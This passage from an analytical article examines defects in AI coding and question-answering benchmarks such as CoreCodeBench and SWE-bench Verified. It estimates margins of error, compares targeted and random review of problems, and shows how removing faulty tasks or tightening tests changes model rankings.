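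| Model | All 91 | Verified 48 | Other 43 (implied) | Verified minus other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.1% | 39.6% | 32.2% | +7.4 points |
| Kimi K2 | 28.4% | 27.9% | 29.0% | −1.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% | 23.3% | +3.6 points |

The samples are too small to support Fu and colleagues' conclusion that the close agreement rules out data quality as an explanation for the low scores. The confidence intervals for the other multi-function problems imply that AC Rates vary from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 35 to 42 points, depending on the model. If the Difficult set is similar, the differences in the last column have margins of error of 14 to 17 points, and Gemini 3 Pro's true advantage on verified problems could be anywhere from −10 to +25 points.

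If half of the other 43 problems were described so badly that models passed none of the relevant tests, the expected difference would be about 20 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 14 for Kimi K2 and 13 for Claude Opus 4.5. The results for Gemini and Claude fit this, while Kimi's is just outside its margin. Most bad descriptions would make a model fail only some of the tests, so the comparison would be even less likely to detect them.

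It does, however, provide good evidence for the weaker conclusion that rejected descriptions are not the main reason these problems are hard. On the 48 verified problems, Gemini 3 Pro's AC Rate has a margin of error of about 12 points, so its true rate is probably no higher than 52%. Even with descriptions that reviewers had approved, the best model failed about half or more of the relevant tests. Unfair tests could still contribute to the difficulty, since the reviewers did not assess them.

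### Reviewing the problems that strong models fail

If defective problems make up a large share of a strong model's failures, reviewers can find them faster by inspecting those failures. In the worst case for CoreCodeBench, 85 of every 100 problems that the strongest model fails would be defective, compared with about 21 of every 100 in a random sample. Also in the worst case, 35 of every 100 failures would be defective for a model that passes only half of the sound problems.

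Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of sample in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*. Their benchmarks contain generated multiple-choice questions about machine learning and finance rather than coding problems, but the same reasoning applies. If the answer key is wrong, a strong model will often choose the right answer and be marked wrong.

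For each benchmark, an expert solved a random 10% of the questions, then a sample of those that Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 had answered incorrectly. The work took about 24 minutes per question. These are the errors they found in the answer keys:

| Benchmark | Random sample | Incorrectly solved sample |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 3 of 100 | 1 of 15 |
| Corporate finance | 0 of 80 | 0 of 47 |
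| Personal finance | 0 of 22 | 1 of 26 |
| Total | 3 of 202 (1.5%) | 2 of 88 (2.3%) |

The error rate was slightly higher among the incorrectly solved questions, but five errors in total are too few to show a real difference. The low rate among these questions is still reassuring, because they were the most likely to have wrong answer keys. Targeted review finds more faults when a benchmark has more of them. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, 59.4% of the problems that o3 struggled with had serious faults.

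Reviewing only failed problems misses weak tests that let wrong answers pass. It also can't give the defect rate for the whole benchmark. To estimate that rate, reviewers must also check a random sample of passed problems and weight each group's defect rate by the number of problems in the group.

Suppose a model fails 100 of 500 problems and passes the other 400. Reviewers find 40 defective problems among the 100 failures and 2 in a random sample of 50 passes. The estimated total is 40 + 400 × 2/50 = 56 defective problems, or 11.2%. Pooling the reviewed problems would give 42 out of 150, or 28%.

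Reviewing only one model's failures also favours that model. For example, two equally good models might each pass 720 of 900 sound problems and, by luck, 20 of 100 defective ones, so both score 74%. The benchmark's makers then inspect the first model's failures and remove the 80 defective problems among them. The first model passed all 20 of the remaining defective problems, but the second passed only about four. The scores are now 80.4% and 78.7%, although neither model is better. Benchmark makers can reduce this bias by reviewing every problem that at least one of several models failed, preferably using models from different companies.

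### How much rankings change

Wang and colleagues recalculated public leaderboards after removing the tasks their auditor had flagged. On SWE-bench Verified, removing only the tasks with major faults raised the top 15 agents' scores by four to five points. The top four agents kept their places, and most of the others moved by no more than two places.

Removing tasks with minor faults as well raised scores by 11 to 13 points and moved some agents by as many as eight places. An agent called Warp fell from 11th place to 15th when only tasks with major faults were removed, but rose to fourth when those with minor faults were removed too. After the second removal, only about three tasks separated fourth place from 15th, so very small differences in what counts as a fault could rearrange most of the list.

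The evidence for the smaller changes is stronger. People checked 25 of the major faults flagged in SWE-bench Verified and fully confirmed 92%. In a separate sample from 12 benchmarks, where the auditor had not seen records of past attempts, they fully confirmed 63% of 30 minor faults.

On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, removing both kinds of defective problems moved one agent from seventh place to second and another from fifth to twelfth, while the leader stayed first.

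Correcting weak tests can also change rankings. *UTBoost* (2025) reports the effects of adding tests to SWE-bench Verified and repairing its parser, the program that reads the test results. These corrections changed 11 of 45 rankings and exposed 169 wrong answers that had passed. The top two agents, which had scored 55% and 54.2%, both dropped to 53.6%.

Rank changes like these need a baseline, because agents with nearly equal scores will swap places after almost any change to the tasks. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) provide one in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*. They used stricter tests to correct the verdicts on passing answers from the 30 agents that ranked highest on SWE-bench Verified in September 2026. The stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passes and reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs whose scores had differed.

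Dong and colleagues then removed the same share of passes at random, which also reversed about eight pairs. The original order of neighbouring agents was therefore mostly noise, and correcting the tests did not produce a reliable new order. But the correction did narrow the group of agents statistically tied for first place, from 23 of the 30 to five.

The two corrections to SWE-bench Verified change scores in opposite directions. Removing flagged tasks raises scores by about ten points, while stricter tests would cut a score of 76% to about 63%. Both corrections could be right, since the first deals mainly with correct solutions being rejected and the second with incorrect solutions being accepted, although some of the stricter tests may be unfair. Defects in a benchmark therefore don't necessarily make its scores too low.

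Removing faulty problems can also leave model rankings almost unchanged. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026), a study of generated code that misuses software libraries, removed 3%, 6.1% and 7.7% of the problems in three coding benchmarks because they were unclear or wrongly tested. The rank correlation between the model rankings before and after removal, where 1 means the same order, was 0.98 and 0.99 in two experiments and 0.88 in the third, which measured how well models repaired code. Wang and colleagues removed a much larger share of problems from SWE-bench Verified.

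Claude Opus 4.5 leads Gemini 3 Pro by one point on CoreCodeBench's Development problems. If 21.45% of the problems are defective, the gap formula implies that a five-point difference in the models' pass rates on the defective ones could produce this lead. Sampling error alone could also explain it.

Claude leads MiniMax-M2, which scored 23.12%, by 45 points. Even if Claude had passed every defective problem and MiniMax-M2 none, defects would account for only about 21 of those points. Claude would still lead by about 30 points if the models were scored on only the sound problems.
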